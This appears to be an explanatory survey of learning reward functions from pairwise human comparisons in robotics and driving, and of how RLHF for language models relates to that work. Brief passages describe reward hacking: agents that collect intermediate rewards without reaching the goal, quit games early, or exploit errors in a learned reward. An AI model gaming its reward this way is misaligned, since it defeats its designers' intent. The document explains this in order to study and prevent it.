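# Learning Rewards from Pairwise Comparisons in Robotics and Driving, and What RLHF Took from It

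## What it means to learn a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine what people want. A person sees two of the machine's possible behaviours and says which is better. The machine uses many such answers to estimate a reward function, which gives each behaviour a number, and then searches for behaviour with a high number. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers have worked on these methods since about 2011, using robot arms, swarms of small robots, simulated cars and video games. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots, also relies on such comparisons.

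A passenger watches two versions of a car overtaking a slower one. In the first, the car stays behind until late, then swings out and passes with half a metre to spare, taking four seconds. In the second, it moves out early, leaves a metre and a half, and takes six seconds. The passenger says the second was better. That answer is a comparison, and the pair of overtakes is a query.

The state is the positions and speeds of both cars and the shape of the road at a given instant. The action is what the car does with its steering and pedals. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a Stanford thesis on these methods, Bıyık (2022) requires a state to contain everything needed to predict what comes next as well as possible, so a description without the other car's speed would not qualify. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete overtake, and a segment is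 a short clip cut from it. The policy is the rule the car uses to pick an action in each state.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, and for that it needs a number to push upwards. The reward function provides it. In the simplest version an engineer first chooses some features, meaning measured properties of a trajectory, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. With two features, the smallest gap to the other car (in metres) and the duration (in seconds), the reward of an overtake is

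$$R = w_{\text{gap}} \times \text{gap} - w_{\text{time}} \times \text{duration}.$$

The car has to learn the weights, which set how much each feature counts. The late overtake earns $0.5\,w_{\text{gap}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}}$ and the early one earns $1.5\,w_{\text{gap}} - 6\,w_{\text{time}}$. If the passenger meant the answer, the early overtake has the larger reward, which is true exactly when $w_{\text{gap}} > 2\,w_{\text{time}}$. So the car has learned that a metre of clearance is worth more than two seconds to this passenger, but not how much more. No number of such answers can determine the overall scale of the weights, because multiplying both by ten leaves every comparison unchanged. But the car can now apply what it has learned to overtakes the passenger has never been shown, which is why it learns a reward instead of a list of approved manoeuvres.

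### Why designers ask for comparisons

An engineer could write down the reward's weights without asking the passenger for comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that reinforcement learning has had its great successes on tasks where someone could specify the reward. In their examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would construct it. Even grasping an object has no reliable measure of success, as Daniel, Viering and colleagues report in *Active Reward Learning* (2014). The numbers designers choose can also be close to arbitrary. In reinforcement learning for medical treatment, for example, designers have given the death of a patient a reward of −60.

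A machine optimises whatever reward it gets, so a poor reward can teach it the wrong behaviour, which is worse than slow learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers call this reward hacking.

People can also teach a machine by showing it what to do, but some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. A passenger can take the wheel of a car, though perhaps not for every manoeuvre. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) lists aggressive driving as hard to demonstrate, along with the motion of a many-jointed robot arm. A person usually has to steer such an arm by remote control, and the result is often clumsy. Demonstration is harder still in swarm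 robotics. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, point out that an expert can hardly act as one small robot among many, and usually knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do.

Judging a motion is easier than producing one, so someone who could never guide a robot arm through a good motion may still recognise one. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, starts from this idea.

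People could also rate behavior out of ten, but they would need to keep a consistent scale, which a comparison doesn't require. A passenger who gives the first overtake a seven has to remember what a seven meant when rating the hundredth, and a few alarming overtakes in between may well have changed their standard. Sadigh and colleagues say that people find it difficult to put a number on a trajectory, and Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains" and equally useful for learning. Numerical scores can still work, at least for a task as narrow as grasping. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, the journal version of their work, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) had the robot ask its expert for ratings.

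The drawback of comparisons is that each one carries very little information. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, whereas a demonstrated overtake records what the driver did at every time step. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls learning from comparisons alone very inefficient, because yes-or-no answers have to determine a continuous function of many dimensions. Roboticists have therefore put a lot of effort into choosing queries well. Longer clips do not solve the problem, because people judge them less reliably. For this reason *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed collection of comparisons, still uses short segments of equal length.

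### Two neighbouring methods: inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an expert's demonstrations to infer the reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights on given features and computes the best policy for them. It then changes the weights so that the expert's trajectory scores higher than every policy found so far, and repeats both steps until the approximation is good enough.

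Learning a reward from demonstrations has two weaknesses. First, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward that gives every state the same number makes all driving equally good, including the expert's, so it fits the demonstrations but is useless. The algorithm therefore needs a further condition, such as requiring the expert's actions to win by a margin. Second, the inference assumes that the expert performed nearly as well as possible, which, according to Bıyık, is rarely true of people operating robots. With comparisons, the machine produces the trajectories and the person only judges them, so the person doesn't have to operate the robot well. The robot can also carry out these trajectories, whereas it may not be able to copy a human teacher's movements.

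Still, preference learning differs little in principle from IRL. Both infer an unknown reward function, IRL from demonstrations and preference learning from comparisons. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, notes that researchers generally formulate preference learning as an IRL problem, and Bıyık starts from a Bayesian version of IRL and replaces the demonstrations with comparisons.

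TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns from live ratings. A trainer watches the machine and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The machine learns to predict these signals and chooses the actions for which it predicts the most approval. It is not obvious what these signals measure. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret TAMER as treating each signal as an estimate of how well things will turn out if the machine takes this action and acts as well as possible afterwards. A later method, COACH, treats the signal as relative to the machine's current behavior, so a mediocre action earns praise if it improves on what the machine normally does. A comparison avoids this particular ambiguity because the person judging can see the alternative on the screen.

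Live ratings also take up the trainer's time. Christiano and colleagues argue that using human feedback directly as the reward would require too much of that time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They say that TAMER and some other methods do learn a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where the machine can learn the desired policy fairly quickly.

### The loop

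Most of the methods that learn from comparisons run through the same cycle:

1. The learner shows a person two trajectories.
2. The person says which is better, and the learner records the answer.
3. The learner updates its estimate of the reward, so that preferred trajectories tend to score higher than rejected ones.
4. The learner improves its policy under the new estimate.
5. The improved policy supplies new trajectories, and the cycle starts again.

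Each step requires a design decision. Step 1 needs a rule for choosing which pair is worth asking a person to compare. Because people make mistakes and change their minds, the update in step 3 needs a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person picks one option given the rewards of both. The steps can also overlap, since a learner can keep improving its policy while it waits for answers.

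Collecting comparisons throughout training is more complicated than gathering them all at the start and training once, but it has two advantages. First, an untrained policy produces uninformative trajectories. A passenger who has only compared cars drifting off the road has revealed nothing about how much clearance they want when overtaking. Second, an estimated reward is wrong somewhere, and a policy that maximises it will tend to exploit the errors. Fresh comparisons of the current behaviour expose them. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting such errors.

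### From swarm robots to deep learning, 2011 to 2017

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently developed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One was the French team around Riad Akrour, which wanted to train swarm robots without a simulator. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and small, cheap robots differ from one another in ways that a simulator misses. In the team's method, the robot performs a candidate policy and an expert ranks the performance against earlier ones. The robot then fits a scoring rule to the rankings and searches for a policy that scores well and also differs from what the expert has already seen. The robot grouped its own sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each performance by the share of time it spent in each cluster, rather than by engineered features such as its distance to a wall.

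In a maze task, Akrour and colleagues' method needed an average of 39 performances before the robot reached the goal, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly and learned no scoring rule. With two robots exploring an arena together, it needed about a tenth as many performances as the search. These results are encouraging evidence that a learned score can stand in for the expert between questions. They are weaker evidence about people, because the "expert" was a program that preferred whichever policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner, and the experiments ran in a simulator.

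The other starting point was *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues in Marburg and Darmstadt. They objected that conventional reinforcement learning can deal only with numerical rewards, and they ranked the actions available in a given state instead of whole policies. The method matters to this history more for its formalism than for any use of human judgment because, as Wilson and colleagues later remarked, it involves no exchange with an expert and relies on a known reward function to produce the rankings.

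More formal work followed in 2012. The German group set out a general framework in which a person's preferences need not rank every pair of trajectories. For example, a treatment that shrinks a tumour faster but is more toxic may be incomparable with a milder one. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues had the robot choose its next performance based on how useful the expert's judgment of it was likely to be. The method needed about two dozen rankings on each of two standard test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment. Wilson and colleagues asked for comparisons between pairs of short clips that started from the same state, because they thought people could judge these better than complete performances. The clips lasted ten time steps in most tasks and a few seconds of riding in a bicycle simulation. They also tested their method with an automated expert.

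In 2014, Daniel and colleagues applied active reward learning to grasping with a robot hand. The robot asked an expert to rate only some of its attempts, and the reward it learned carried over to a similar task. This method is related to comparison learning but is not an instance of it, because the expert rated attempts instead of comparing them.

Two papers that appeared about a month apart in the summer of 2017 learned rewards from real people's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced hand-written features with neural networks and trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from choices between clips of one or two seconds. Sadigh and colleagues, working on driving, kept to a small set of weights and had the computer construct the pairs of trajectories whose comparison would rule out the most candidate weights.

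### RLHF for language models

In RLHF for language models, the machine's behaviour is a piece of text. Developers start from a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate sample answers written by people. Raters then see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences by giving each response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as. The method existed before the name RLHF, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to papers from 2021 and 2022. They note that Christiano and colleagues, whom later authors often cite as the origin of RLHF, called their work preference-based reinforcement learning.

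RLHF's procedure looks much like the passenger's, with the prompt in place of the road and the response in place of the overtake. This similarity doesn't prove that RLHF came from the work on robots and cars, because both fields commonly model choices with a formula from 1950s statistics, which two groups could have adopted without reading each other's work. The remaining question is which parts of RLHF came from the work on robots and cars and which arose separately.

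## Turning a person's choice into an estimate of the reward

A passenger comparing two overtakes can misjudge a gap, lose concentration or press the wrong button. If a learner rules out all reward weights that disagree with any answer, one mistake can eliminate the correct weights, and two contradictory answers would eliminate every candidate. Most methods therefore treat each answer as evidence and use a choice model to calculate how probable that answer would be under each candidate reward function.

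### The standard choice model

Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the list of features of a trajectory $\xi$, and $w$ the list of weights. The reward is the same weighted sum as before, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For a query with trajectories $A$ and $B$, let $\psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$ be the difference in their features. Then $A$ leads $B$ in reward by $w \cdot \psi$. The standard model gives each trajectory a share of the probability in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

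$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \psi}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R(A)}$ gives the second. If the rewards are equal, the person picks $A$ half the time. The probability of picking $A$ rises to 0.73 if its reward is higher by 1, 0.88 if higher by 2 and 0.98 if higher by 4. So the model predicts many mistakes between trajectories of similar quality and few when one is much better.

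The formula comes from a method for ranking items from paired comparisons, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength, and set the chance that one item beats another to the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{R}$ gives the formula above. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the rule to choices among any number of options. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). For robots, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses Luce's general version, with one term in the denominator for each trajectory on the screen, and supports it with research from psychology, neuroscience and the study of travel demand.

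### Updating the estimate after an answer

Suppose the car measures two features of an overtake, its speed and the gap it leaves, each in units of its typical variation. The car's model includes three kinds of passenger. One cares only about speed, with weights $(2, 0)$, one cares about both equally, with weights $(1, 1)$, and one cares only about the gap, with weights $(0, 2)$. Before any answer, the car assigns each a probability of one third. It then shows the passenger a query in which overtake $A$ is 0.6 units faster than $B$ but leaves a gap 0.8 units smaller, so $\psi = (0.6, -0.8)$. The passenger chooses $B$.

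Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs. The car multiplies its old belief in each candidate by the probability that such a passenger would have answered $B$, then divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to one:

| Weights (speed, gap) | $w \cdot \psi$ | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Belief after the answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
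| (0, 2) | −1.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The car now assigns a higher probability to passengers who care about the gap, but it still assigns some probability to every other type of passenger. Its average estimate of the weights has moved from $(1, 1)$ to about $(0.63, 1.37)$.

Suppose that in the next query the first trajectory is a full unit faster and only half a unit closer, and the passenger picks it. The probability of that choice under the three candidate weights is 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, so the beliefs become about 0.26, 0.44 and 0.29. The balanced weights are now the most probable because the two answers favor opposite candidates and the balanced weights explain both fairly well. The order of the answers doesn't affect the result. The calculation assumes that the passenger's taste stays the same and that a mistake on one query doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

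### Handling many features with a sampler

A car can list three candidates, but real weights vary continuously, and a reward usually has more than two. Bıyık and colleagues' driving simulator has four features: distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. Trying twenty values for each weight would give 160,000 candidates. Ten features would give about ten trillion, and applying Bayes' rule requires summing over all of them.

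Metropolis samplers avoid computing this total. The sampler starts at some weight vector and proposes a random one nearby. It scores each vector by how well it explains all the answers so far, combined with any prior belief about the weights, and divides the proposal's score by the current one. If the ratio is above one, the sampler moves to the proposal. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. Both scores would be divided by the same total, so the total cancels in the ratio.

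After the passenger's first answer, for example, a proposed move from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$ has a ratio of $0.83/0.55$, or about 1.5, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move about two thirds of the time. In the long run, it visits each candidate in proportion to the probability the car assigns it, so the learner can use the visited weights to approximate the full distribution. Bıyık and colleagues use only 100 such samples at a time.

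The sampler takes many steps because consecutive samples resemble each other. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reduce the work by running it only occasionally. They keep a large set of weight vectors and, after each new answer, multiply each vector's importance by the probability of that answer under that vector. Eventually a few vectors hold most of the importance, and the set no longer represents the distribution well. When this happened in one experiment, they ran a chain of five million steps and kept 10,000 new vectors from it.

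### What comparisons cannot reveal

Error-free answers can't reveal the scale of the weights, but in the standard model the scale does change the probability of each answer. A passenger with weights $(0, 4)$ would choose $A$ in the first query with a probability of only 0.04, compared with 0.17 for $(0, 2)$. The scale estimated from many answers therefore reflects how consistently the person answers. Researchers often add a parameter $\beta$ for consistency, so that the chance of choosing $A$ depends on $\beta\, w \cdot \psi$. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a passenger with strong feelings and poor attention can give the same answers as one with mild feelings and good attention. For this reason, comparing the sizes of two people's weights doesn't show which of them cares more.

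A single robot doesn't need the reward's scale, because the best behaviour is the same at any scale. Akrour and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length one, and Bıyık and colleagues score an estimate by the angle between it and the true weights.

Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every trajectory, since it cancels in the difference $R(A) - R(B)$. This too is harmless as long as every trajectory gets the same amount. But many methods learn a reward for each time step, and a constant added to every step adds more to a long trajectory than to a short one. Knox and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. If a learner adds two points to every step, the vehicle gains one point for each step before it arrives, so its best policy is never to arrive. Yet both rewards fit comparisons between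 segments of the same length equally well. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason researchers often make every episode of a task the same length.

People's mistakes can be useful to the learner. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot can choose a safe action worth zero points or a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses ten points otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is above ten points. A person who judges outcomes without making mistakes will rank winning above the safe action, and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is nine or eleven. Even infinitely many of these answers won't show whether the robot should gamble. If a person makes more mistakes when outcomes are close in value, their answers give the learner some information about the size of the differences as well as their order.

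### The maximum-margin fit

The first preference-based policy learning method did not use probabilities. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues looked for the smallest weights that let each preferred trajectory win by a margin of at least one. Because experts make mistakes, they allowed the fit to fall short, at a price:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \cdot \big(\phi(\text{better}_i) - \phi(\text{worse}_i)\big) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

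Here $\xi_i$ is the shortfall on comparison $i$, and $C$ sets the size of the penalty for a shortfall. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with many features, and a small robot can solve them on its onboard computer.

The method returns a single weight vector with no measure of uncertainty. Given only the passenger's first answer and a $C$ of at least one, it returns $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which means that the passenger dislikes speed. The answer doesn't justify that conclusion, since a passenger who likes speed but likes a wide gap more would also have chosen $B$. The three-candidate calculation avoided this mistake partly because it excluded negative weights from the start, but it also kept several explanations under consideration.

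The maximum-margin fit doesn't measure its own uncertainty, which is a particular problem for a robot that has to decide what to show next. In Akrour and colleagues' method, the fit gives zero weight to any kind of sensor or motor reading that hasn't yet appeared in a trajectory, so the robot has no reason to try anything new. Their 2012 method kept the margin idea but considered all the weights consistent with the expert's rankings. They thought a full Bayesian treatment would scale poorly, because their policies could have thousands of parameters and a tiny change in one could completely alter the robot's behaviour. The maximum-margin fit is a good choice when computing power is scarce and the answers are fairly reliable, but a Bayesian fit is better when the learner uses its own uncertainty to choose queries.

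### Limiting the size of mistakes

The same team soon adopted a Bayesian method, but with a different model of error. In *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), a person never errs when the difference in reward exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Below it, the probability of choosing $A$ rises in a straight line. With $z = w \cdot \psi$,

$$P(A) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < -\delta \\ \dfrac{\delta + z}{2\delta} & -\delta \le z \le \delta \\ 1 & z > \delta. \end{cases}$$

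The learner doesn't know $\delta$, so it assumes that every value between zero and some maximum $M$ is equally likely and averages over them. For differences smaller than $M$, the result is a formula that it can evaluate directly:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \log\frac{M}{|z|}\right).$$

Akrour and colleagues let the threshold differ from one answer to the next. With a fixed threshold, one unusually large mistake could stop the learner from finding weights that fit all the other answers. A varying threshold also suits tasks in which the person's goal changes or several people take turns answering.

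$M$ is in the same units as the reward, so a designer can decide how large a difference nobody would get wrong. The danger is setting it too low. If $M$ were 1 in the overtaking example, the answer $B$ would permanently rule out the speed-only passenger, whose reward difference is 1.2. The standard model never rules anyone out, but it also makes large mistakes very improbable. At a difference of 10, it allows about one error in 22,000 answers, and a person can press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by assuming that a fixed share of answers are random.

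In *Interactive Robot Education*, an earlier account of the method, Akrour and colleagues tried it on a small wheeled robot that had to find and approach another robot. They judged its performances themselves. In all five runs, five answers were enough for the robot to learn a policy that reached the goal. In one run the judge gave a wrong third answer, and the estimated reward became highest for having nothing in sight. The estimate recovered after one more answer.

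With simulated teachers, the team could vary both the teacher's real error level and the level the learner assumed. When the learner assumed a less reliable teacher than it had, it improved slowly and kept showing poor trajectories that were hard to tell apart, so the teacher made more mistakes. The team also needed fewer queries than Wilson and colleagues on two standard control problems, for instance about 15 instead of 20 on a simulated bicycle. But they attributed the bicycle result to a smaller search space, so it provides little evidence about the error model.

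### Letting people answer "about equal"

If two overtakes look the same to the passenger, a forced choice amounts to a coin toss that the learner will treat as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", building on a 1977 paper in *Management Science* on thresholds of indifference. Their model has a parameter $\delta \ge 0$ for the smallest difference a person can notice:

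$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - w \cdot \psi}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

The formula for $B$ is the same with the sign of $w \cdot \psi$ reversed. When $\delta$ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the model reduces to the standard one. When $\delta$ is one and the trajectories have equal rewards, a person answers "about equal" 46% of the time.

An answer of "about equal" is also evidence about the weights. If the passenger had given that answer for the first pair, with $\delta = 1$, the beliefs would have gone from one third each to 0.32 for speed only, 0.42 for the balanced weights and 0.26 for the gap only. The balanced weights become more likely because only under them are the two overtakes nearly equal in reward.

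In simulations with 100 random reward functions, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues compared learners that used these answers with learners that discarded them. Using them helped in the driving task and two robot tasks, but made little difference in a simpler linear system. The option still helped when the learner didn't know $\delta$. But the team tested it only on simulated teachers that followed this same model, and left it out of their studies with people. Real people may answer "about equal" for other reasons, such as boredom or dislike of both trajectories. The option probably helps most when many queries contain near-identical trajectories, which depends on how the learner chooses its queries.

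### Tastes that a weighted sum cannot express

A weighted sum can favour higher or lower speeds, but not a moderate speed. Engineers can get around this through the design of the features. In the driving simulator, for example, the speed feature is the squared distance from a target speed, so the engineer has already decided which speed is best.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its only assumption about the shape of the reward is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A comparison raises the estimated reward around the preferred trajectory and lowers it around the rejected one, and the estimate stays uncertain far from any trajectory the person has judged. The paper also replaces the logistic formula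 with the probit model, in which normally distributed noise disturbs the person's judgment. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the reward, so the paper fixes the reward at zero for one arbitrary set of feature values.

They tested the method in simulations of driving and of a robot that tosses objects into baskets. When the true reward contained squared terms, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than the weighted-sum model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

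In the study with people, a robot arm played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Ten participants each gave the targets scores that were hidden from the robot, then compared pairs of shots. After 15 queries per method, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of the answers to new queries, compared with 62% for the weighted sum. Participants then rated the best shot each method had found on a nine-point scale, giving the Gaussian process an average of 6.9 and the weighted sum 3.4. A Gaussian process trained on random queries scored 5.1, so the choice of queries also mattered.

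The size of this advantage is partly due to the task. The features were the speed and angle of the shot, and a weighted sum of these is always highest at an extreme, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle. Each participant also answered only five test queries. Still, the study shows that a flexible reward can do better within 15 answers when people's preferences peak between the extremes. With many features, a flexible reward requires heavy computation, so a weighted sum of well-chosen features is more practical.

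### Whether people judge by summed reward

All these models assume that a person compares the rewards collected during the two trajectories. Knox and colleagues object that people also consider where a trajectory leads. They describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will prefer the first.

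Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best available one. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward to expect from state $s$ with the best possible behaviour, and $Q^*(s, a)$ the total if the machine first takes action $a$ and then behaves as well as possible. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big],$$

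and the logistic formula then applies to the difference in regret, with the lower regret favoured. Suppose a van pays one point per step until it reaches its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both cost two points, so the summed rewards are equal. But the wrong turn has a regret of four, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

To compare the models, the team recruited people online for a delivery game on a grid. Participants learned what each event was worth in dollars and drove the van themselves before comparing short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. The improvement is modest, since these losses correspond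 to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for a person's actual answer. A separate test supports the explanation, because among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

The regret model also produced better policies from small sets of answers. With large sets, both models led to nearly optimal driving. The team had collected extra comparisons purely to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than a van moving at random.

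The regret model requires a learner to work out the best possible behaviour for every reward it considers. This takes a lot of computation, so Knox and colleagues use an approximation. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best action. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this requires them to know too much about how the world responds to actions. It proposes an intermediate model, in which people consider the reward so far and what the policy they are watching is likely to do next.

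The choice between the regret and summed-reward models matters most for short clips. The two models predict the same answers when both trajectories start from the same state and run to the end of a task with no randomness. When clips stop before the task ends, a learner that wrongly assumes people compare summed reward will mistake how far each action falls short of the best one for that action's reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this problem.

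How people judge may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer participants towards judging by either summed reward or regret. Showing people the relevant totals worked for both, as did training them to judge in the chosen way. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant only for some models and settings. Training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people out. These results suggest that neither model describes a fixed human habit, and that a designer can choose a model and help people answer accordingly. All four researchers had also worked on the original regret study, so the two studies are not independent.

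Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the earlier experiment could not distinguish regret from the possibility that people judge a clip by how much it improves the van's prospects. The two are identical when each action has only one possible result, as in the delivery game. They differ when chance affects the results, because a bad decision can then turn out well.

Most language-model training treats a whole response as a single action, which largely removes the differences between these models of human choice. The differences reappear when a rater sees unfinished reasoning and has to guess where it is heading. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this case.

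## Choosing which two trajectories to show

A passenger's answer can carry at most one bit of information, and most answers carry much less. An answer adds nothing if the car can already predict it, or if the passenger has no preference between the two overtakes and picks one at random. Ten answers that each carry a full bit could identify one reward function among 1,024 equally likely candidates, but at a tenth of a bit per answer, this would take at least a hundred answers.

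In active query selection, the learner uses a rule to score every possible pair of trajectories and shows the person the pair with the highest score. The usual baseline is to draw pairs at random. Random selection sometimes works well, so a rule has to reduce the number of answers needed by enough to justify its computing time.

### Disagreement between plausible policies

Wilson and colleagues (2012) had the learner estimate a policy directly, without first learning a reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and favours whichever clip is closer to what that policy would do from the same starting state. The learner keeps a probability for every possible target policy, updates these probabilities after each answer, and samples plausible policies from them.

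Their simpler rule, query by disagreement, picks a random starting state, draws two plausible policies and simulates both for a few time steps. If the two clips differ by more than a threshold, the expert sees them. Otherwise the learner tries another starting state, and after a set number of failures it uses the most different pair it has found. At the threshold, the expert has a 95% chance of answering correctly under their choice model, so the rule also avoids pairs that an expert would find hard to tell apart.

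Their second rule, expected belief change, generates many candidate pairs and calculates how far each possible answer would shift the learner's beliefs. It averages the two shifts for each pair, giving more weight to the more likely answer, and picks the pair with the largest average. This rule took about ten times as long to compute and did slightly better on three of the four test problems.

How much either rule helped depended on the problem. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change taught the learner as much as more than 500 random ones. The rules also helped a great deal in balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks many policies behave almost identically, so random pairs tended to look alike and to repeat earlier ones. With a swinging two-link robot, the learner found the target policy after only 25 random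 queries, which left little to improve. On the simulated bicycle, the rules barely beat random choice. Wilson and colleagues started every clip near balance, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart and good policies are not rare.

### Expected improvement over the best so far

*APRIL*, also from 2012, always compares a new trajectory with the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues wanted a competent policy, and cared about an accurate reward only as a means to it. Their rule therefore scores a new trajectory $A$ by the reward the robot can expect from the better of $A$ and the current best, $B$:

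$$\text{EUS}(A) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max\big(w\cdot\phi(A),\; w\cdot\phi(B)\big)\big].$$

The name EUS stands for expected utility of selection, and the average $\mathbb{E}_w$ runs over all weights consistent with the answers so far.

In the earlier example with three kinds of passenger, overtake $A$ is 0.6 units faster than $B$ and leaves a gap 0.8 units smaller. Only the passenger who cares solely about speed would switch from $B$ to $A$, gaining 1.2 points. If all three kinds are equally likely, showing $A$ alongside $B$ adds $1.2/3 = 0.4$ points to the expected reward, while showing a second copy of $B$ adds nothing.

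To avoid averaging over all these weights, Akrour and colleagues fit two maximum-margin weight vectors, one for the case where the expert prefers the new trajectory and one for the case where the expert doesn't. Each vector counts for more if it fits the earlier answers easily. In an artificial test, this shortcut stayed close to a more exact calculation, but it became less accurate as the number of features grew from 10 to 100, and random selection caught up with it.

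*APRIL* compared its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round on the simulated cancer treatment and in about seven rounds on Mountain Car. *APRIL*'s method caught up on both after 15 rounds, with only one yes-or-no answer from the expert per round. However, the expert was a program that didn't make mistakes.

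Daniel and colleagues' grasping robot similarly chose which attempts an expert would rate, and used its estimated reward for the rest. It requested ratings as its grasping policy improved, so the expert rated grasps the robot was currently learning from.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proposed scoring a query by how many candidate rewards its answer would rule out. If the possible reward weights fill a ball, a query cuts the ball with a plane through the centre, separating the weights that give $A$ the higher reward from those that give $B$ the higher reward. If people never made mistakes, each answer would remove one side completely, and the best query would cut the remaining volume in half.

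Since people do make mistakes, each candidate loses only part of its probability. A candidate that gave the passenger's answer a probability of 0.23 keeps 23% of its previous probability and loses 77%. The volume removed is the total loss across all candidates, before the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the rule as

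$$\max_{A,B}\;\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\mid w)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\mid w)]\big\}.$$

The two terms are the volumes removed by the two possible answers. A query's score is the smaller volume, so that the learner makes progress whichever way the person answers.

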